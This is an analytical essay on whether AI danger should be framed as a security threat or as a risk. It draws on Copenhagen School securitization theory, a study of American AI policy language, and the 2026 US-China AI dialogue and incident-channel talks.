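# Presenting AI Danger as a Risk Rather Than a Security Threat: Desecuritization, Riskification and International Cooperation

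## Threats, risks and ordinary politics: the theory behind the proposals

In international relations, securitization means successfully presenting an issue as an existential threat that justifies measures outside normal politics. The Copenhagen School, a group of researchers around Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, developed the idea in the late 1980s and the 1990s to explain how governments come to treat some problems as matters of survival. Writers on artificial intelligence have since adopted it because governments describe AI both as a shared hazard and as a prize in a contest with rivals. Some of them draw practical advice from it. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 American texts on AI and concluded that managing risks leads to more durable and more cooperative policy than identifying threats does. An obvious weakness of this advice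 is that a government that no longer treats a danger as an emergency may be less willing to give up money, speed or military advantage for the sake of restraint.

One danger that often comes up in these discussions is an AI model that helps somebody build a biological weapon. A minister can describe it as a weapon in the hands of an enemy, such as a hostile state or a terrorist group. The government's job is then to stop that enemy by keeping the most capable models secret, giving the intelligence services more freedom to act, and perhaps cutting off the enemy's supply of chips.

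The same minister can describe the danger as a risk. No specific attacker is about to strike, but the conditions for an attack exist, such as AI models that will coach a novice through laboratory work and companies that synthesize DNA without checking the order. The response is to work on those conditions year after year, by limiting what models will do in biology and screening DNA orders.

A minister can instead treat AI danger as an ordinary policy question. Safeguards that block help with weapons also block some legitimate vaccine research, and testing costs companies money, so legislators negotiate over how much safety to require.

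All three speeches describe the same model, but they tend to make different responses sound reasonable. However, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the biological case to show that a state worried only about its own national security might order the same limits and DNA screening, and protect everyone else by accident.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a 1995 chapter, Wæver argued that calling something a security problem is a speech act, meaning that saying it amounts to doing something, as when someone makes a promise or names a ship. A state representative who applies the word "security" to a development claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. Wæver accepts that something is therefore a security problem when elites declare it to be one. He was objecting to a debate among researchers over which problems really were security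 problems, and whether these included pollution, poverty and migration as well as military threats.

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned this into a full scheme in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. As Morsut and Engen (2023) summarize it in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, a securitizing actor points to an existential threat to a referent object, meaning the thing that has to survive (a state, a society, an ecosystem), and asks for exceptional measures beyond normal politics. If the audience does not accept this, there is only an attempt, which the theorists call a securitizing move.

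*Translations of Security* (2022), by Berling, Gad and colleagues, including Wæver, describes a case with all the parts of a securitization. On March 11, 2020, the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said on live television that the coronavirus threatened Denmark's citizens, healthcare system and welfare state, and announced an immediate two-week lockdown. Frederiksen was the actor, the citizens and the welfare state were the referent objects, the lockdown was the exceptional measure, and Danish viewers were the audience. Climate change, which had dominated the general election less than a year before, dropped out of view.

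The theory does not imply that the virus was harmless. Somebody securitizes an issue by persuading people that it is a security threat, whether the danger is real or invented. This is easy to forget in arguments about AI, where "you are securitizing this" can sound like "you are making this up".

Calling an issue a security threat is powerful because it puts the state's survival first. A state that ceases to exist cannot deal with any other question. Wæver takes this structure from Clausewitz's account of war, in which each side has a reason to commit everything it has and the outcome is victory or defeat. He thinks the word "security" carries this structure into any field where people use it, including nonmilitary ones. Speeches about winning the AI race follow the same pattern.

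The thing to be protected can also be larger than a state. Buzan and Wæver later wrote about macrosecuritization, which means presenting a danger as a threat to humanity as a whole, above national rivalries. Drawing on their account of why this is hard to sustain, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain that states and civilizations hold up better than humanity as objects of protection, probably because they face a definite other, which strengthens a group's sense of who it is.

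### Why its founders wanted less security

The Copenhagen School preferred desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency mode and back into ordinary political bargaining. In *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, Hansen (2012) quotes the 1998 book's description of it as the "long-range option" and traces the preference to Wæver's analysis of détente, the easing of the Cold War in Europe.

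During the Cold War, communist governments in Eastern Europe could define almost any contact with the West, or any demand for reform, as a threat to the survival of the system, and then crush it, if necessary with Soviet tanks. More outside pressure only gave them better excuses. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, concluded that the West had to stabilize the status quo to overcome it. If the Eastern regimes felt less threatened, they would have fewer grounds for treating trade, travel and argument as matters of survival. Wæver's slogan for this approach was "less security, more politics!" He writes that détente did not in the end bring about the revolutions of 1989, though it arguably softened the regimes in a way that made their sudden collapse possible.

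The underlying worry is that whoever can declare an emergency can abuse that power to take control of an issue, and Wæver does not think that anyone can easily prevent this. However, a leader who says that survival is threatened also puts their own authority at risk, because the claim can fail, as it did in 1989, when nobody within the ruling elites wanted to step up and call the others to order.

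Wæver's discussion of the environment is closer to the situation of AI, because the environment had not yet become a security matter and the question was whether to make it one. The argument for doing so was that it would mobilize people. Buzan wrote that national security had "an enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization", and environmental dangers seemed large enough to need urgent and unprecedented responses. Wæver collected several objections. Environmental damage is mostly unintended, whereas security politics developed around contests between opposing wills. The security label also calls up a centralized state response centered on military and intelligence agencies, which is poorly suited to a diffuse global problem. It encourages people to look abroad for the source of trouble and overlook their own part in it. It also defends the status quo, whether or not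 the status quo deserves defending.

These objections seem to apply only partly to AI. An AI accident involves no hostile intent, and a country that looks abroad for the danger may miss the one in its own laboratories. But a terrorist with a pathogen acts with intent, as does a rival government that wants military superiority. The objection about intention is therefore strong for some AI dangers and almost irrelevant to others, which is one reason why people who agree about the theory still disagree about the advice.

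Buzan came to prefer treating the environment as part of the economic agenda, where producers, consumers and tax officials would have to count environmental costs. This is normal politics, in which people handle an issue through debate, bargaining and trade-offs against other goods. Hansen points out that, for the Copenhagen School, to politicize an issue is to claim that it matters to society and to open it to dispute. An issue that nobody discusses has therefore not entered normal politics. Silencing an issue in this way is one of the four forms of desecuritization that Hansen distinguishes.

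In Hansen's account, Jef Huysmans criticized the preference for desecuritization as technical and managerial, with little genuine political or ethical content. Hansen also points out that a government can declare a threat but cannot desecuritize an issue by declaring the threat over, because the declaration keeps people talking about threats. To desecuritize the issue, people need other terms for discussing it and have to start using them.

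### Riskification

By 2012 a number of writers were arguing that risk had effectively become the new security, in that governments were making exceptional measures permanent and aiming them at hypothetical dangers. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, thought this conflated two different things. He argued that presenting an issue as a risk, which he called riskification, is a separate kind of speech act with its own rules. He applied the idea to climate change, which many scholars believed governments had securitized.

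Corry defines a threat as a direct cause of harm, such as a missile or an invading army, and a risk as a condition that makes harm possible. In the biological example, the direct cause is whoever releases the pathogen. The conditions include a model that can generate instructions for making it, a supplier that does not check its customers, and a city that cannot detect an outbreak early. Conditions have no intentions, so they cannot be deterred. But removing one lowers the chance of harm from every possible attacker, including those unknown to intelligence services, and in some cases from accidents too.

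Securitization and riskification assume different kinds of cause, so they lead to different kinds of plan. Securitization calls for defending the referent object against the threat. Riskification calls for "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm", a phrase of Corry's that Morsut and Engen quote. A threat has a definite source and is expected within a definite time, while a risk may come from several directions at an unknown date. Because a risk has no point at which the emergency ends, Corry envisions long-term governance, closer to building codes than to mobilization.

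Defense acts on the outsider and leaves the protected thing more or less as it is, whereas riskification acts on the protected thing itself, through permanent programs that make it less vulnerable and increase its capacity to govern. This difference matters most for the question of restraint, because a country that treats AI as a risk has to change its own laboratories, companies and habits. Its leaders have to ask people for sacrifices, sometimes the same ones they would ask for against a threat, but without an opponent to beat. Corry's scheme explains why the resulting policy could be gentler toward other countries, but it gives no particular reason to expect that people will accept those sacrifices.

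Finally, the speaker can justify different measures in each case. An existential threat can excuse secrecy and emergency powers, because survival overrides the usual rules. A risk is a reason for safety margins, resilience and a greater capacity to govern, all of which can operate within the rules. Morsut and Engen point out that Corry does not say who does the riskifying. They assign that role to people in a position to draw up such plans and legitimize precautionary measures. For AI, these would presumably be regulators and their expert advisers.

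The theory relies heavily on precaution, which means acting against a possible harm before anyone has established how likely it is or exactly how it would come about. Ordinary prevention, by contrast, deals with familiar hazards, such as car crashes, for which there are good statistics. A safety margin is an everyday example of precaution. An engineer who is unsure of the load builds a bridge to carry several times the expected one, and an AI developer could similarly stop well short of the capability at which tests begin to show danger. Morsut and Engen note that risk researchers have moved from defining risk by probability to defining it by uncertainty, which allows the concept to include catastrophes whose odds nobody can calculate.

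Precaution is not inherently mild, though. Aradau and van Munster's *Governing Terrorism through Risk* used it to help explain how governments dealt with terrorism after September 11, 2001. A government that acts on merely possible harms can also act against people who have so far done nothing.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare threat, risk and normal politics in a scheme adapted from *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024). The version below adds a row for the biological example.

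| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something valued, whose survival is at stake | Conditions that could lead to harm to something governable | Something that people can measure, adapt and modify |
| Plan of action | Defend it against an outside danger | Improve its governance and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit through trade-offs with other goods |
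| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautionary measures, including safety margins | Giving up some of one good to get more of another |
| AI help with a biological weapon | Secret models, emergency powers, action against a named enemy | Limits on what models do in biology and screening of DNA orders, with room for error | Testing and reporting rules whose cost legislators weigh against medical and commercial gains |

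The boundary between the risk column and the normal-politics column is the easier one to miss. In normal politics, safety is one good among several and can be outweighed by the others. A safety margin in Corry's sense is supposed to hold even when it is expensive, because nobody knows how close the danger is. If the margin is relaxed whenever a company or ministry finds it inconvenient, safety is being traded off against other goods, whatever the official documents call it. Much of what is called risk management is probably this kind of trade-off.

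### A separate logic, or security in a milder form?

Corry argues that risk politics is not a form of securitization. He thinks keeping the two apart preserves the precision of the Copenhagen School's concept and helps show what politics looks like without securitization. Other scholars distinguish risks from threats but place both within securitization. *The Securitisation of Climate Change*, a 2016 book by Thomas Diez, Franziskus von Lucke and Zehra Wellmann, includes a security dimension and a risk dimension in a single framework of securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells likewise write of "risk-based securitization" and "threat-based securitization", and distinguish both from normal politics.

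This disagreement affects what the advice about AI can achieve. If Corry is right, a government that stops talking about enemies and starts talking about risks has left security politics behind. If Diez and his colleagues are right, it has only adopted a milder form of security politics, in which it still presents AI as a special threat to something precious and could easily go back to treating it as an emergency.

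Corry has some historical support. Berling and colleagues point out that security thinking developed around the state, war and the political exception, while risk thinking developed around the private, economic management of everyday dangers. But they argue that the two have been merging for decades, as officials ask experts of every kind to rank terrorism, pandemics and climate change on one list.

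Covid-19 shows how hard it can be to classify a real case as securitization or riskification. Berling and colleagues say that some would see a classic act of securitization in Frederiksen's speech, though they themselves think more was going on, since health officials, a doctor and the head of the police stood at lecterns alongside her and gave the message their own meanings. Morsut and Engen, however, use pandemic lockdowns and compulsory masks to illustrate riskification, because the authorities explained these serious measures openly and the public saw them as legitimate. This seems inconsistent with their own account, in which riskification replaces exceptional short-term measures with long-term governance, since an immediate two-week lockdown is both exceptional and short-term. If specialists can classify the same policy either way, we should not expect to tell which logic is at work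 from the policy alone, and a change of vocabulary in an AI document is weak evidence that the politics has changed.

### What could go wrong with risk

Corry said from the start that riskification has "its own advantages and dangers", and a decade later he described one of the dangers. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) examines what happens when scholars of existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) put risks in the place of threats. A threat is specific, which limits the emergency it justifies. Because the conditions that make harm possible are everywhere, demanding emergency powers against them may lead to a deeper and wider securitization than anyone originally wanted.

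Hobson and Corry's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019, which starts from the possibility that some future technology will let small groups cause mass destruction. They read it as leading to global surveillance and to policing that acts before any crime. They also distrust "humanity" as the thing to protect, because somebody has to decide what humanity's interest is, and they suspect it would be the powerful states. The trouble comes from combining the unlimited scope of risk with the exceptional means of security. This is a reason for taking Corry's separation of risk from security seriously as a norm, even for those who doubt that it describes how governments behave.

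The opposite danger is that talk of risk produces committees and little else. The history of biological weapons offers some evidence on what makes states give up weapons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recall that states first dismantled their biological weapons programs because of national security calculations, and only afterwards negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States gave up a working program to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons. The Soviet Union also signed the convention but secretly continued its program. American restraint came from a judgment about enemies and did not require talk of a shared risk to humanity at the start.

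Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favor the language of risk but acknowledge its limits. They say that President Biden's 2023 requirement, made by executive order, that developers of models above a certain threshold report on their training and test results fits comfortably within normal politics, since the pharmaceutical and aviation industries have similar rules. But they think a system in which a government or an international agency registers, monitors and controls every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitizing AI first.

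## Threat language and risk language in American AI documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells base their advice on an analysis of language. Their 25 American texts came from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, CNN and *The New York Times*. To find the government texts, they searched official websites for documents that explicitly linked AI with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", starting from the vocabulary of securitization theory and adding codes after a first reading. They then counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

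Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw their clearest contrast between President Biden's October 2023 executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. "Regulation" accounts for 20.32% of the codings in the order and 3.34% in the report, while "militarization" accounts for 1.60% in the order and 10.67% in the report. "Risk" makes up another 42.24% of the order's codings, and the report mentions China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the White House presented AI as a risk to manage, while the commission presented it as part of a contest with a rival.

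*Presenting AI Danger as a Risk Rather Than a Security Threat* suggests that defense and security bodies talk about threats because that is their job, while ordinary departments turn dangers into routine regulation. The party in power may matter too, since most of the threat-based texts date from President Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. The paper treats the evidence on presidents as inconclusive and points out that Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government reads more like a risk text.

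The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the two documents differ in author, purpose, president and date (the study's reference list dates the commission's report to November 2019, four years before the order). A commission on national security will discuss armed forces more than a president who is also giving instructions on hiring and health care. In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2020 Congressional Research Service briefing also in the collection, "militarization" accounts for 43.7% of codings, about four times the commission's share. Yet the research service explains issues to members of Congress and does not campaign for emergency measures. The code seems to reflect a text's subject as well as its writers' alarm.

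The totals for all 25 texts are more informative. Because "risk" has about three times as many codings as "threat" (1,135 to 383), overlaps with other codes are compared here as shares of each term's codings. "Regulation" overlaps with 5.8% of "risk" codings and 1.8% of "threat" codings, as the theory predicts. "Militarization" overlaps with similar shares of "risk" codings (2.4%) and "threat" codings (2.9%), but with 7.1% of "adversary" codings. Although these overlaps involve only a few dozen passages, they suggest that military language goes with having an enemy more than with using the word "threat".

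A policy's language can also hide the legal powers behind it. Biden's 2023 order is the text that scores highest on risk language, but it relied on powers designed for war and emergency. In his message to Congress about the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Biden invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for the parts on foreign customers of American cloud companies. He used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report on their largest models. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this reporting with the drug and aviation industries, but Congress set up regulators for those industries, and Biden had no such law for AI.

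Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. One repeal is weak evidence against the claim that risk management leads to more durable policy, especially since Trump would probably have repealed a threat-based order by Biden too. Still, the study's main example of risk language did not prove durable.

### Scientists who speak for humanity

Most of the scientific texts treat humanity, not the United States, as the thing to protect. Three of them are statements that Chinese and Western scientists issued at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in Oxford in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. In the Beijing statement, the scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and recommended technical research and international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify this as risk-based macrosecuritization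 because the scientists express urgency without asking for emergency powers.

They classify the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023 as threat-based. Its signatories called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They label it this way because it concerns extinction and compares AI with dangers that have justified exceptional measures. But the statement names no attacker and uses the word "risk" twice, so in Corry's terms it looks at least as much like riskification. If a statement counts as threat language because it is frightening, then advising people to talk about risk comes close to advising them to sound less worried.

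The statements from the dialogues are probably the best evidence in the collection that people from rival countries can agree on risk language. But the scientists risked little by signing, and none of them could commit a government. Other experts described the danger in national terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, wrote in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* about protecting the "free world" from rivals such as China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found a similar position in Project 2025, a policy agenda from American conservative think tanks.

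### Does the language produce the cooperation?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend moving AI from threat language to risk language and then, over the long term, into normal politics. They think risk language suits international negotiations because it lets governments acknowledge a serious danger without keeping everyone in a permanent emergency. But they admit that people who constantly hear about diffuse risks may come to see insecurity as normal and start policing themselves.

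The study contains no data on cooperation. To show that risk language helps, someone would have to compare negotiations and find that governments using it agreed to things they would otherwise have refused. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also say their approach will need trust among international actors, but trust is a large part of what risk language is supposed to create.

A shared vocabulary may do little to help negotiators agree. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which terms occur within 15 words of each other in official AI texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. The term with the most connections is "risk" in the American texts, "high risk" in the European ones and *anquan*, which means both safety and security, in the Chinese ones. The terms most closely associated with safety are "robustness" in the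 American texts, "health" in the European ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. Guo and Zhang infer that the three governments are regulating different things under the same names. That is a strong conclusion to draw from word patterns, but an American and a Chinese official who agree to reduce "AI safety risks" could easily have agreed on less than they think.

### Calm language and the price of restraint

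The other doubt about risk language is whether it can persuade anyone to accept financial losses. If a government delays a company's new model by six months, the company loses sales immediately and can estimate how much. The benefit, a somewhat lower chance of a disaster that might never have happened, is spread over everybody in the world. In normal politics the company will lobby hard against the delay and few people will lobby for it. An emergency can change this, because legislators do not usually weigh national survival against a company's revenue. Describing safety as a trade-off, by contrast, invites opponents to reply that the losses are too large.

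This fits Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's concession that government control of every highly capable model would probably require securitization first. If they are right, calm language could be enough to bring about reporting and testing but not a binding limit on what companies may build.

Alarm creates urgency without determining what people do with it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up development of artificial general intelligence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a state might attack a rival's data centers if it thought the rival was close to a decisive lead. But in one of their examples rivalry helps, because a government that makes companies protect their most advanced models from Chinese theft also keeps those models away from terrorists.

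Urgency can also arise without an enemy. American drug companies accept years of trials before they can sell a product, and Congress made the rules much stricter in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in other countries. People were frightened and angry about a drug, and legislators responded through ordinary lawmaking. AI safety advocates can take some encouragement from this, although the stricter rules came only after a disaster, and delaying AI, unlike delaying a sedative, could give a rival state a military advantage.

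### The most dangerous level of alarm

Gideon Futerman argued in 2025 that more government alarm makes the world less safe before it makes it safer. Futerman calls a government "awake" to the extent that it takes superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) seriously, believes that whoever builds it could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and sees something connected with it as an existential threat. The most important distinction is whether the government sees the AI or China as that threat. Futerman describes three ways AI development might slow down, which depend on different amounts of alarm.

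Ordinary public worries could lead to costly regulation with hardly any threat language. Workers who fear for their jobs, parents who worry about their children and people who dislike deepfakes might form a coalition strong enough to win it. Human gene editing and genetically modified crops in Europe slowed down without claims that humanity was about to die out. But such a coalition may care only about the products people see, leaving companies free to develop more powerful systems internally.

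Fear of AI itself could lead to more ambitious measures, such as a treaty with China. This might happen after an accident, but only if people blame the AI. If they blame terrorists, China or one company's carelessness, politicians may conclude that they need better AI of their own sooner.

The remaining route is through national security. Officials would have to become so convinced of the power of superintelligence that they saw any project to build it, including their own, as a danger to their country. They might then accept a verified treaty, or a standoff in which each state threatens to sabotage the other's projects. Futerman considers this fragile because it could fail if officials thought China had hidden data centers, or that their own were too well protected to attack.

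Futerman calls the stage between mild concern and this last state of mind the "valley of doom". A government there understands that AI could decide the balance of power but doesn't accept that building it may endanger the builder. It therefore races, and gives more weight to arguments about China than to arguments about jobs or shared danger. Nathan Sears's 2023 dissertation, on which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also rely, offers historical support for this part of the argument. Sears found that where national security became the dominant way of talking about a threat to humanity, the great powers put their own power first. One example is the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

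This partly favors low-key framings. Talking about AI as product safety or engineering at least does not push the government into the valley. But the public-worry route needs people to be loud, and a technical discussion that only specialists follow will not create a coalition of angry voters. Keeping quiet also will not stop generals, companies and rival politicians from raising the alarm about China. A calm approach therefore probably works best when it seeks publicity without naming an enemy.

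Futerman offers a way of thinking about the choice more than a finding. Futerman admits that "awake" combines several things into one scale. A government could be very worried about AI-designed pathogens but indifferent to superintelligence, and such a government would be hard to place on the curve. Nobody has measured how deep the valley is or whether any government has crossed it.

### From "safety" to "security" and "dominance"

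Since 2025 the British and American governments have moved away from the language of safety, but the new names of their AI institutes only partly describe the institutes' work. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In July 2025 the institute also launched a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The new name sounds more like ordinary technical administration, but the Commerce Department told the center to look for hidden dangers in the AI systems of foreign adversaries.

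The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. Yet the plan includes a proposal to make federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, the kind of measure people propose when they describe AI danger as a risk. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) to secure "continued technological dominance". *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) refers to "a race for global technology dominance", and *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to "national and economic security and dominance".

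These phrases are about winning, and none of them is a claim that the United States will otherwise cease to exist. Futerman thought in 2025 that Washington was in a general technology race and did not yet see AI as a struggle for survival. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, describes a further step, in which AI companies increasingly work for armed forces and present themselves as supporting their government's goals. Bego warns that this could deepen distrust between countries, and that governments may keep AI spending high for strategic reasons even if investors lose confidence.

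*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is mainly about AI and cyberattacks. In it, Trump promises to confront "any and all threats to our country" and to enhance "our global AI dominance". The word "risk" occurs only in "insider-risk", and "safety" doesn't occur at all. The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified test, which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Securitization theory would predict both the secrecy and the leading role for an intelligence agency. However, Trump explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, and companies take part voluntarily.

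On the Chinese military's news site, 王 (2026), in *美发布新版人工智能行政令* ("The United States Issues a New AI Executive Order"), reported that an early draft of the order gave the government 90 days of early access to a model, that people in the industry pressed for 14, and that the White House settled on 30. Bargaining of this kind is normal politics, whatever language accompanies it. The same article presents the scheme as a way to pursue American hegemony and export American standards. This is only one article, but it supports the worry about threat language, because a testing program that might have reassured Chinese military readers was presented to them as part of a bid for dominance.

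In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in their letters, websites and policy documents, though the legal definition stays the same (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). NIST, the federal standards agency, edited its web page *Super intelligence* (2017) the next day, but the page still describes the agency's work as testing, guidelines and standards. Anyone who repeats the word count on these documents will have to allow for a change in vocabulary that doesn't reflect a change in the technology.

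The new name could still do some harm. Futerman wanted people to distinguish ordinary technological competition from a race to superintelligence, so that a government could stop the dangerous project without falling behind on everything else. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Hammond keeps that distinction by reserving the new term for systems that exceed human experts. But the order applies the term to everything the law already defines as AI, so officials who want to restrain superintelligence in the narrower sense now have no separate word for it.

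Developers gave up very little under either threat language or risk language. Biden legally required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they filed paperwork and gave up some confidentiality. Under the June 2026 order, a company that chooses to take part waits up to 30 days before it shares a model with its other trusted partners. When Trump renamed the technology, leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed an accord. According to Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence*, they promised internal controls, outside assessments and oversight by their boards, but nobody can enforce the promises in court. Rivalry with China has cost an American company far more. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in a single quarter of 2025 after the Trump administration restricted sales of its H20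 chip there. Washington restricted the sales to hold back a competitor, and did not limit how fast American developers could work.

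## The US–China AI talks of 2026, read through four ways of leaving security behind

In 2026 American officials, whose own documents often described AI in terms of races and dominance, had to agree on wording about AI with China, their rival in that race. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By the last meeting the two governments had started an official dialogue on AI and promised each other a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lene Hansen's four forms of desecuritization help in judging how far this took AI out of security politics.

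### Three summits and a trade negotiation

American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Members of Biden's National Security Council and State Department attended, and the two sides announced no joint measures. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called this a big victory for Biden because China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. But the Biden administration had adopted much the same rule for itself a month earlier, so the agreement hardly changed US practice.

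Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), by analysts at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, found few major new deals and predicted that later meetings would limit risks without resolving the core conflicts. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, was more impressed. The United States had eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, though it kept strict limits on the best chips and the machines that make them. China had suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026. The contributor also saw the start of work on institutions to deal with the two countries' vulnerability to each other as a profound achievement, though it attracted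 less attention.

The first AI dialogue of the Trump period was part of a trade negotiation. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry, who placed it in the eighth round of the economic and trade consultations, alongside tariff cuts and plans for a trade council and an investment council. According to China's state broadcaster CCTV, the round took place in New York, and the two chief trade negotiators, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, led the discussion of AI. The subject had moved to trade negotiators from the national security officials and diplomats who handled it in Geneva.

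A few days later, Xi came to Washington. The Chinese government summed up the visit in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is seventh on the list, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the arrival of two pandas at the Atlanta zoo. The two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", to hold the next exchange in November, and to open a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Separately, their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

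The American text is nearly identical to the Chinese one, as the quotations in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show, but the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, wherever Beijing wrote "AI". The American text also promises the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text promises it "in" November. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the version the Chinese government published the next day does not use it.

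Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. These questions were still unanswered in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

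In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he asked his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries the speech, reports that Trump agreed to the alert channel in September while saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

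On November 16, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips again. The new rules also cover chips in data centers outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the presidents had agreed on one substantial point. He said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI system should launch a major military operation on its own.

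It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and in AsiaOne's report of the interview, he describes what the presidents agreed and mentions no session between officials. The presidents met for about an hour and also discussed trade and the Strait of Hormuz, so if their conversation was the round, it left little time to compare test methods. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they settled on minimum guardrails for AI safety. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and its report does not explain what the guardrails are, so it is weak evidence of anything beyond the military commitment.

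### What the two governments gave up

Neither government gave up much on AI itself. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. No company delayed a model because of it. Keeping the promise about military decisions could become a disadvantage if autonomous weapons begin to win battles that slower human commanders lose, but neither side has published a way to check whether the other keeps it. The incident channel would require each side to give up some secrecy, but only when it is used. Both governments made larger concessions in the trade negotiation, where they agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and China temporarily set aside its mineral controls. They did this after confrontations in the spring of 2025 showed each how much the other could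 harm its industry. No comparable harm has yet pushed either of them to make such concessions for AI safety.

### Change through stabilization

Hansen built her classification from other scholars' case studies. She treats the forms as ideal types, so a single case can combine several. For each form, she asks what happens to the line between friend and enemy and how much room it leaves for public argument.

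In change through stabilization, people start to discuss an issue in terms other than security while the larger conflict remains in the background. The original case is the détente that Wæver studied. Hansen quotes Wæver's view, from the late 1980s, that "the East-West conflict is not a conflict to be solved". Wæver wanted the two blocs to manage it, and to move more and more of their dealings into forms of competition that neither would treat as a security matter. For this to work, each side has to recognize the other as legitimate. Diplomats in the Helsinki negotiations on European security used the words "détente" and "human rights", which helped reassure the Eastern governments that some change at home would not destroy them.

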